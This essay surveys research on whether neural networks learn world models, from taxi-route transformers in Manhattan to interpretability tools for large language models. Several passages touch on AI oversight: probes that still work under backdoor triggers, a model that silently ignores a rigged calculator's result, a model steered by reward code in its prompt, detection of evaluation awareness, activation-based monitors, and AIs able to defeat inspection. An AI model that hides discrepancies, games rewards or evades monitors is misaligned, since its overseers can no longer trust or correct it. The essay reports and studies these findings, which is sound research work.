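Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each ride in their data is a list of tokens: the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as N or SW, and a token that ends the ride. The network never receives coordinates or the name of any intersection along the way.

The city's taxi records give only the start and end of each trip, so the researchers generated the turns in between. In one dataset, every ride takes the shortest path. In another, it takes the shortest path after simulated traffic has slowed some streets at random. In the third, the taxi wanders at random, and the destination is wherever it stops.

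All the trained networks looked excellent at first. Their top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their routes between new pairs of intersections were valid. The compression, distinction and detour tests separated them:

| Training routes | Training rides | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid rides, 1% random detours | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
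| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

The best-known result from this study is that accuracy dropped sharply after very small disruptions. The experiment replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, without closing any streets. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, however, Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, and Quanta Magazine gave a similar account. The figure fits the networks trained on shortest paths, but replacing 1% of turns made no difference to the network trained on random walks, whose internals Beckmann's team later examined.

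### A map with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by a network's outputs from 6,400 rides that the network generated between random pairs of intersections. An algorithm traced each ride across the real intersections, using real streets wherever it could. When a ride took a turn that doesn't exist, the algorithm added a false street and chose the end point that let the ride continue for as long as possible. In the main version, a false street could span at most half a mile, and no intersection could have more than four exits.

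Even for the random-walk network, the resulting map was tangled. Some streets left an intersection heading north-west and ended up to the east of it, and others would have needed flyovers. The algorithm couldn't fit 1,987 of the rides.

The researchers rejected the possibility that the network had the right map and only made occasional mistakes. They took correct rides and changed a random direction in a fifth of them, to match the share of the network's own rides that were invalid. The map drawn from these corrupted rides was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's rides.

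But this control covers only isolated errors in otherwise correct rides. After one wrong direction, the remaining turns are still valid from a real intersection, and the algorithm can often reconnect them with a single false street. A network that has lost track of the taxi's position could give a turn that fits one wrong intersection and then a turn that fits another, so the algorithm would have to keep adding false streets. The tangle could therefore arise because the network has a bad map, or because it has a good map but has lost track of where the taxi is.

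### The map in the activations

Beckmann and colleagues studied the random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token. They gave each intersection its own direction, or *feature*, by taking its average activations and subtracting the average over all intersections (a difference of means). To locate the taxi on a new ride, they picked the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this method was correct at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

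They then tested whether the network uses these features by "teleporting" the taxi. In each scene, the taxi is at an intersection X, one move from its destination. Another intersection, T, is also one move from the destination but requires a different move. The researchers subtracted the feature for X at layer 11, added the feature for T, and checked whether the network now chose the move that would be right from T. It did in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 8% when they used random intersection features and 0% with no edit.

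That figure is slightly inflated, because they had used the same 200 scenes to choose the layer and the strength of the edit. Across all eligible scenes, the success rate was between 82% and 87% for this network and two smaller ones trained on random walks.

A map also needs streets. Feeding an intersection's average activations straight into the network's output step gives a probability for each of the eight directions. Counting every direction above 1% as legal recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. But the network could encode that a street leaves to the north without encoding where it leads, so the researchers ran two more tests:

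- In the *steering test*, they inserted one intersection's feature, fed in a move, and recorded which intersection's feature grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets.
- In the *probing test*, they trained eight linear probes, one per direction, to predict the feature of the intersection that the move would reach. The probes were right on 89.2% of queries at intersections left out of the fitting, including queries about turns the taxi didn't take. With shuffled targets, they were right 0.03% of the time.

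Only the steering test intervenes on the network, but it is less dependable than the probing test. When Beckmann's team trained a smaller network, its steering score fell by almost half late in training, while its probing score and its driving both improved. The team treats a high steering score as good evidence that a network encodes streets, but doesn't treat a low score as evidence that it doesn't.

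The features also reflect geography. A linear function fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude of the others with an R² of 0.988. On an untrained network of the same design, the same procedure gave 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude. An untrained network's activations still depend on its input tokens. Rides through neighbouring intersections tend to share origins and destinations, which probably gives those intersections similar averages.

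Without a control, a researcher who found 0.53 in a trained network might well have reported a rough map of Manhattan. The rise from 0.53 to 0.988 is the evidence of learning, but it doesn't show that the network uses these coordinates, which the researchers did not test.

### A running position and a compass

The network seems to track its position by updating a recent estimate, rather than by adding up all the turns since the origin at every step. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the position features from earlier tokens cut the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the features of the earlier moves left it at 99.0%. Keeping only the last six positions gave an accuracy of 91.7%.

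Knowing the legal turns doesn't get a taxi to its destination. For that, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the bearing θ from the taxi to its destination, and averaged the activations in each group to get μ. Then they combined the averages into two directions:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ) μ

v_sin = Σ sin(θ) μ

Projecting the network's current activations onto these two directions gives the coordinates of a point, and the angle of that point is the bearing. On new rides, the median error was 18.1°, less than half the gap between N and NE.

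The model uses the compass to steer the taxi. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi's path over the next 12 moves differed from that bearing by a median of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi reached only 23% of destinations 18 to 32 moves away, down from 94%. Removing a random pair of directions instead had almost no effect.

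Another direction in the activations controls how much the taxi wanders. The network was trained on random walks, and its own routes also include long detours. Its successful routes were 3.7 times as long as necessary. Subtracting this direction reduced that to 1.3 times, while the share of rides ending at the destination fell only from 95% to 89%. The network evidently copied the long routes from its training data, since it could produce much shorter ones.

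### How a good map produces bad routes

The network stores 4,516 intersection features in 1,600 dimensions, and 90% of their variation lies in 244 of those dimensions. Storing more features than dimensions, along partly overlapping directions, is called *superposition*. The angle between an intersection's feature and its nearest neighbour averages 48°.

The cosine of 48° is about 0.67, so a signal of strength s for the true intersection also registers as 0.67s for that neighbour, leaving the true one ahead by only 0.33s. Beckmann and colleagues restored weak signals to a strength of 509 in one experiment, which gives a lead of about 170. In the worst failures the typical strength was 171, which gives a lead of about 57. Stray activity along other intersections' directions is often around 50, so a wrong intersection can easily register more strongly than the true one.

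Many of these mix-ups are harmless. Intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to have similar features, which Beckmann's team call *affordance packing* (an affordance is an action that a situation allows). The intersections fall into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of features are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, its next turn will still be legal, and it can then use its record of recent positions to correct the mistake.

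A similar grouping appeared in the inductive bias experiments on Othello and the five-square corridor, where it looked like a sign that networks overlook the real state. This network does distinguish the intersections, and the grouping makes its errors less serious.

In a rerun of the rides used to draw the tangled map, 57% of the illegal turns came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such moments made up only 5.4% of all moments in the rerun, and the position signal was unusually weak in them. They make up 0.1% of moments in ordinary rides. Random walks rarely produce them, because the walks tend to end near where they began. The median distance from origin to destination is 9 moves in training and 32 in the rides used to draw the map.

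Beckmann's team sorted 1,681 illegal turns by what was active in the network just beforehand. They also removed the stray activity, without changing the signal for the true position, and measured how much of the probability of an illegal turn went with it:

| Just before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| A similar but wrong intersection is the most active | 25% | 80% |
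| The right intersection is the most active, but wrong ones still promote their own turns | 24% | 90% |
| An unrelated intersection is the most active | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up is active and stray activity is high | 16% | 74% |

Nearly all the rest were due to chance. The test picks turns at random according to the network's probabilities, so it occasionally picks one with a very low probability.

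The same account explains the detour results. A single forced turn had no special effect on the position signal. But the harshest version of the test forces the taxi, three times out of four, to take the legal turn to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Those turns nearly always lead away from the destination, so the taxi is still far from it late in the ride.

The compression result is the most surprising. Of 146 sampled pairs of routes, 94 failed the compression test, yet in all 94 the shared intersection could be read correctly from the activations at the end of both routes.

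The failures came later, in the continuations. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved only the destination, from 1–4 moves away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167. The test therefore mostly measures how long this network can continue a route before going wrong, rather than what it is supposed to measure, which is whether the network treats two routes to the same place alike.

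### Supplying the true position

If the network has a good map and loses its place on it, supplying its true position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's feature at layer 11 after every move and repeated all three tests:

| Test | Unaided | True position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with no illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides under the harshest detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
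| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This is good evidence that later layers can use the map when the position signal is strong. Adding to the signal removes about two thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only about a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures, so a weak position signal may not explain every failure. In some of the remaining failures, the added signal could still have been too weak. Others may be unrelated to position, because in about three in ten of the rides that failed the detour test without the added signal, the taxi made no illegal turn and stopped in the wrong place.

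### Where the outside verdict holds up

The good map belongs to the random-walk network. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the networks trained on shortest paths and found very little:

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleporting works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
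| Next intersection correct (probing test) | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median compass error | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Successful rides under the harshest detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The inside and outside tests give consistent results for these two networks. Both networks have a reasonably good sense of direction but a poor grasp of the street layout, which is roughly what their training rewards. A network trained only on efficient routes gets little practice at navigating from places off those routes.

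The first row may make the networks look worse than they are, because it depends on the averaging method. Vafa and colleagues had used an ordinary linear probe on the same networks and correctly identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path network, Beckmann's team also found that a probe decoded position better than the averages did (92% against 54%). But teleporting the taxi along the probe's directions worked in only 20.5% of scenes, compared with 35.5% for the averages. Position can therefore be decoded from the networks, but neither method found a representation of it that reliably controls the next turn.

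Zhong and colleagues found the same split when they trained their own networks on the shortest paths. Probes decoded the position with 93% to 97% accuracy, while compression scores stayed between 0.11 and 0.14. Their method of training on several tokens at once made the network's activations for two routes to the same place much more similar, but it hardly changed the compression score.

The random-walk network still makes mistakes too, so by the behavioural standard of Vafa and colleagues it hasn't recovered the map of Manhattan, regardless of what its activations contain. But the later work shows that faulty routes don't imply a faulty internal map.

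Some of those mistakes may also come from too little training. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained smaller networks on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance hadn't levelled off after the first. With ordinary next-token training, 85% of rides still succeeded when three out of four turns were random detours. Adding next-latent prediction raised the figure to 95%, and the map drawn from that network's outputs had only scattered, mostly local errors.

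Beckmann's team found that these smaller networks had maps about as good as the large network's but tracked position more accurately. In long rides, the wrong intersection ranked highest at 1.5% of steps for the large network, 0.6% for the small network with ordinary training, and 0.2% for the small network that predicted its own activations. The small networks had trained for six times as long, so this doesn't show that small networks are better at tracking position.

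### Four faults that look alike

An illegal or useless route can come from a missing map, from losing the taxi's position on it, from wrong information about which turns are legal, or from a poor sense of direction. These abilities also appear at different times. Beckmann's team followed one small network through training on random walks:

| Training steps | Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | Compass error | Long rides with no illegal turn |
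|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% | 0.4% | 78° | 1.8% |
| 1,500 | 87% | 9% | 25° | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 71% | 19° | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 98% | 19° | 87% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 99.6% | 18° | 95% |

After 1,500 training steps, the features already encoded most of the legal moves and a usable representation of compass direction. But the network could seldom identify its current intersection, so almost every long ride went wrong. Someone who looked only at the rides would have concluded that the network had learned almost nothing.

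The compression score would have been even more misleading. It was 0.40 at step 200, when fewer than one ride in fifty was legal, and 0.00 at step 1,500. As with the predictor that allows every move, a high score means little unless the network also drives reasonably well.

The random-walk network has a consistent street map but still fails more than a third of rides under the harshest detours, although Quanta Magazine reasoned that a network with such a map could easily have rerouted around obstructions. It probably needs training on rides in which it is still far from its destination late in the ride, and Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding these to its data. That wouldn't be enough for the shortest-path networks, which first need routes varied enough to teach them the streets.

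## Looking for world models in large language models

Beckmann's team could check every position it decoded against a street map of Manhattan. Nobody has an equivalent for a large language model, which is trained on text about subjects as different as tax law and chess. No simulator can supply the correct internal state for a page of ordinary text, so researchers have to get the correct answers from databases or human labellers. They also can't list everything the model might represent. Li and colleagues expected to find at most local models in such systems, and researchers have mostly looked for them one subject at a time. They nearly always look for state representations, either of the real world or of a situation described in the prompt.

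### Maps of places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studied Meta's Llama-2 language models using three sets of places (in the world, the United States and New York City) and three sets of dated items (historical figures, artworks and news headlines). Linear probes could read locations and dates from the models' activations. The representations held up when the prompt changed, and the models represented cities and landmarks in the same way. Some single neurons also tracked place or time. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence against the view that language models learn only superficial statistics.

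But the statistics may already contain the map, as the early word-counting systems suggested. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why. They start from a table that compares how often words i and j appear near each other with what their separate frequencies would predict:

M ≈ log[Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)]

Systems such as word2vec learn a list of numbers for each word from these counts alone, and these lists store the strongest patterns in the table. For some sets of words, each entry in the table depends only on how far apart the things the words name are. January and March, for example, are two months apart, so they are related in about the same way as June and August.

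An invented table for the seasons shows what follows from this:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Leaving aside what all four words have in common, the two strongest patterns are the contrasts between winter and summer and between spring and autumn, each with a strength (eigenvalue) of 0.8. Using them as coordinates puts winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the table contains only word counts. A weaker pattern, with a strength of 0.2, separates winter and summer from the other two and bends the circle slightly.

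The same mathematics gives a circle for the months and a rippled curve for years, which don't wrap around. It also explains why a linear probe can read off a year or a latitude. The patterns are waves of different lengths, and the probe can place a word more precisely with each shorter wave it can use. Karkada and colleagues found the circles, curves and readable coordinates in word vectors trained on Wikipedia, and their predicted shapes also matched the activations of large language models.

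A linear map of cities inside Llama-2 therefore fails the condition that Li and colleagues set for a *learned* model, because an equally simple function can get something similar from word counts. But the map does have something to do with the world. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the months still formed a circle in word vectors of moderate size. The seasons also affect the use of many other words, presumably including "snow" and "harvest", and each month's relation to those words is enough to place it on the circle.

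This explains where the maps come from, but not whether a language model uses them. The evidence that models do still comes mostly from the 2023 experiment in which shifting a city's coordinates made models worse at naming its country.

### Worlds that exist only in the prompt

An investigator can build a small world inside the prompt, so that she knows its true layout as she would with a simulator. She places unrelated words at random on the squares of a grid, walks from square to neighbouring square, and gives the model the list of words she passes. The model can't get the layout from the word statistics of ordinary English, which give no reason to place "lamp" next to "river".

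Park and colleagues (2025) found that after a long enough walk, a model's activations for these words come to mirror the grid. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use this map. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. One of their measures adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words and divides by the total for all pairs. If three words in a row sit at 0, 1 and 2 along some direction, the ratio is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.33. If all three are equally far apart, it is 0.67. The ratio fell as the walk went on, so the models were picking up the layout.

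The researchers then changed where the walk appeared. The model reliably named a legal next word when the walk began its own reply, which it could continue, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and it had to start a new reply. The two cases differed by only a few tokens, and the activations encoded the grid about equally well in both.

In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "go two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy reached about 40% on the 16-word grid, but a model could be right a third of the time by guessing among unused words, without knowing the layout. Only eight pairs on that grid fit the two-down rule, and the prompt showed six of them, which use twelve of the sixteen words. One of the remaining four is the word in the question, which leaves three possible answers.

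The models could follow the rule when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, and some scored above 75%. Lepori and colleagues also found that the models' activations for the words reflected the grid less faithfully when the words reappeared in the example pairs than during the walk. They call a representation like this *inert*, meaning that an investigator can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the task. Leading reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, succeeded sometimes but not reliably.

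In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues got much better results from similar models by first showing them worked exercises. Each exercise had its own walk, example pairs and answer. The words, this time names of fruit, were in different places in each exercise, so the model couldn't copy an answer from one to another. The researchers used five layouts, walks of 48 to 80 steps and up to 32 exercises, with 300 test questions per layout. Accuracy rose with the number of exercises and then levelled off. Nine models from seven families showed the improvement. Exercises also helped when their layout differed from the test question's.

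To see what had changed inside, they trained a probe that gives each fruit a position z and predicts whether fruits u and v are neighbours:

p = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a fitted constant. If β is 2, fruits one unit apart get a probability of 0.73 and fruits two units apart get 0.12. The probe did about as well with no exercises as with 32, so the models were already encoding the layout before any exercises.

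The exercises changed which directions the models used to encode the layout. The new directions were nearly perpendicular to the old ones, and a probe trained on prompts with exercises failed on prompts without them. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the layout from the activations, retraining the probe and erasing again to catch any remaining copies. This hurt the predictions more than erasing random directions did, and the difference was larger when the prompt contained exercises. They point out that random directions are a limited control, because the erased directions might also have carried other information that the task needs.

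A probe that works well on one kind of prompt can stop working on another, even though the model still encodes the same facts. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to monitor a language model.

### Reading activations with fewer labels

In all of these experiments, the investigator decided in advance what to look for. In 2024, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced *propositional probes*, which read out whole statements instead of single variables. If a prompt mentions that Ana is a baker and Tom is a pilot, ordinary probes might detect both names and both jobs without showing who has which job. Feng and co-workers looked for directions in which the activations for "Ana" resemble those for "baker" but not those for "pilot", which let them read out WorksAs(Ana, baker).

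The probes, trained only on simple template sentences, also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The statements they produced stayed accurate in three situations where the model's own answers didn't: when the prompt contained a malicious instruction, when someone had trained a hidden trigger into the model, and when the model relied on gender stereotypes. These statements are close to a list of what the model represents as true about a passage, although the investigator still has to choose the kinds of fact to look for, such as jobs or countries.

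Sparse autoencoders, like the one that helped to detect illegal moves in Othello-GPT, don't need any labels for training. They turn the activations x into features f and try to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of the features, so that only a few are active at a time. This is meant to undo superposition by giving each concept its own feature. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually by looking at the text that activates it most, and the set of features may be incomplete.

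The rebuilt activations also lose a lot of information. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting them at a single layer of a language model usually made it perform no better than a model trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. An investigator who reads only the features could easily miss part of what the model encodes.

Researchers now disagree about whether networks need this kind of untangling. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image network in which hardly any last-layer neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata finds that 99% to 100% of these neurons are easy to interpret when the network is given later architectural improvements but keeps the same size and training data.

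In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons in open-weight language models as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally performed better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So labels are still useful when investigators know what they want to detect.

Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", further training that is supposed to make a model forget dangerous facts. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who judged such a model by its answers would get its world model wrong.

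### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with ordinary English. They start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, measured by

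1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. The reconstruction training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. This reward doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the researchers checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly.

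In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that answer. A separate method that traces the causal influence of features supported this account.

The researchers could also edit a description, run the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and add the difference to the model's activations. In one test, the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions made odd answers much more common. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the model followed the new plan only about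 half the time. The reward edit is more convincing because it didn't mention the answer it produced.

The verbalizer's main weakness is that it can produce statements with no basis in the text. Given a passage about Korean history, it may name a king or a chronicle that the passage never mentions. It gets the general theme right more often than the details, and a statement that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. But these rules of thumb come from checking statements about the text against the text itself, and researchers can't check statements about what the model represents as true in the same way.

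They therefore indirectly tested one such belief, that the model is being evaluated. This belief appeared in descriptions more often when the model was being evaluated, and less often after the researchers made the evaluation more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The verbalizer is also a full language model, which is much more complex than the simple readout function that Li and colleagues require. If the activation encodes only "Korean history", the verbalizer can add the name of a plausible king from its own training. Its descriptions are good hypotheses, but an investigator needs a second method to confirm them.

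A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, uses one linear function per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate results a model uses to reason. The lens's output is shorter than a paragraph of English but leaves much less room for fabrication.

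In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team explained how these results had changed its plans in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. It reports that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text will miss more. Google DeepMind's team had also turned towards practical problems a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

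### Three different aims

Suppose a language model is booking a train journey and avoids the obvious route because it takes one station to be closed. Researchers with different aims would study this in different ways:

| Aim | Question | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Does the model encode that this station is closed? | An answer with a known error rate | Anything the investigator didn't think to ask |
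| Mechanistic interpretability | How does a closed station lead to a different route? | The components involved and what each one does | Beliefs that play no part in the computation she traced |
| World-model extraction | What does the model take to be true about this journey? | Statements she can check and use | How the model arrived at them |

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes the classic description of mechanistic interpretability, which compares it to the way a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. A complete reconstruction of this kind would contain the world model somewhere, but a partial one might explain how a network copies a name from one sentence to the next and reveal nothing about what it believes. Extraction can also succeed without any explanation of the mechanism. Richens and colleagues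 recovered transition probabilities from an agent's choices alone.

In practice, extracting a world model draws on both of the other approaches. A researcher needs to read statements from the language model's activations and use interventions to test whether the model relies on them. She should also be able to put new questions to the extracted world model and use it to predict how the language model would behave if one of the statements changed. No existing tool can do this for a large language model across all subjects.

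### Would a readable world model be enough?

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that achieving this aim would be enough for much of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It describes a hypothetical AI with general human-level abilities whose world model people can read and edit perfectly, but whose goals and plans remain hidden.

The argument starts from the difficulty of stating goals. People care whether a patient is healthy, but developers can reward an AI only for what they can measure, such as normal readings on a chart. The AI may then learn to produce normal readings without making the patient healthy. If developers could find the concept of a healthy patient in the AI's world model, they could reward the AI according to that concept instead. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, so the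 new policy wouldn't inherit any bad goals from the old one. More ambitiously, they could write a planning program by hand that searches the extracted model for good actions.

The essay gives two reasons for considering world models easier to interpret than goals or habits. One is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the structure of the world favours certain ways of dividing it up, so people and AIs will arrive at many of the same concepts. The other is that many parts of an AI have to use its world model, so the model should store its contents in a consistent and stable format. Researchers who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once instead of one feature at a time.

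Reading the world model would also solve the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed it in 2021 with the story of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows it. The AI's internal predictions account for the theft, but the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

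They could train a "reporter" to answer questions from the AI's activations, using cases where they are sure of the answer. A reporter that answers from the AI's world model would get all of these cases right, but so would one that predicts what a person looking at the screen would believe. The two give different answers only when people have been fooled, and the training data contain no correct labels for those cases.

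The same problem affects any probe trained on human labels. It is especially serious for language models, which learn from what people write and so are likely to encode what people believe as well as what is true. Translating activations into text avoids the need for labels, but the ambiguity remains. A description that mentions only the picture on the screen could accurately describe part of an activation and still leave out the theft. The essay is right that perfect access to the world model would solve the problem, but this nearly assumes the solution, because someone would first have to distinguish "the diamond is there" from "people think the diamond is there".

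It is also uncertain whether there is a single world model to read. The essay describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The edited model placed the tower in Rome when the prompt was about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when the prompt was about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The essay suggests that researchers may have missed a unified world model so far, or that one may appear only in more capable systems.

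The experiments with worlds described in prompts are also evidence against a stable format. The rest of the network often failed to use a map that the model had encoded, and the map moved when the prompt contained worked exercises. But these maps were temporary and the models fairly small, so long-established knowledge in a larger system might be better organised.

Some of the contents may also be foreign to us. Othello-GPT's use of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white was a mild case. One reader of the essay replied that even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, people will understand only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI has learned properly and that a human can grasp. Trees and dogs probably qualify. Another reader was optimistic about finding chairs but pessimistic about finding "human values", the kind of concept developers would most like to use as a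 target. An AI could also hold several overlapping versions of a concept, and developers might pick one that matches theirs only in familiar situations.

Finally, a world model doesn't reveal a system's goals. One AI could use an accurate model of medicine to cure people, while another could use the same model to poison them. The essay therefore proposes replacing the policy. But nobody has shown how to extract a world model from a large language model and keep it working, and the essay concedes that an extracted model would stop learning unless developers found another way to update it.

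A sufficiently self-aware AI might have a description of its own goals in its world model, where people could read it. The essay doesn't rely on this, because an AI that self-aware may also be able to defeat the tools people use to inspect it.
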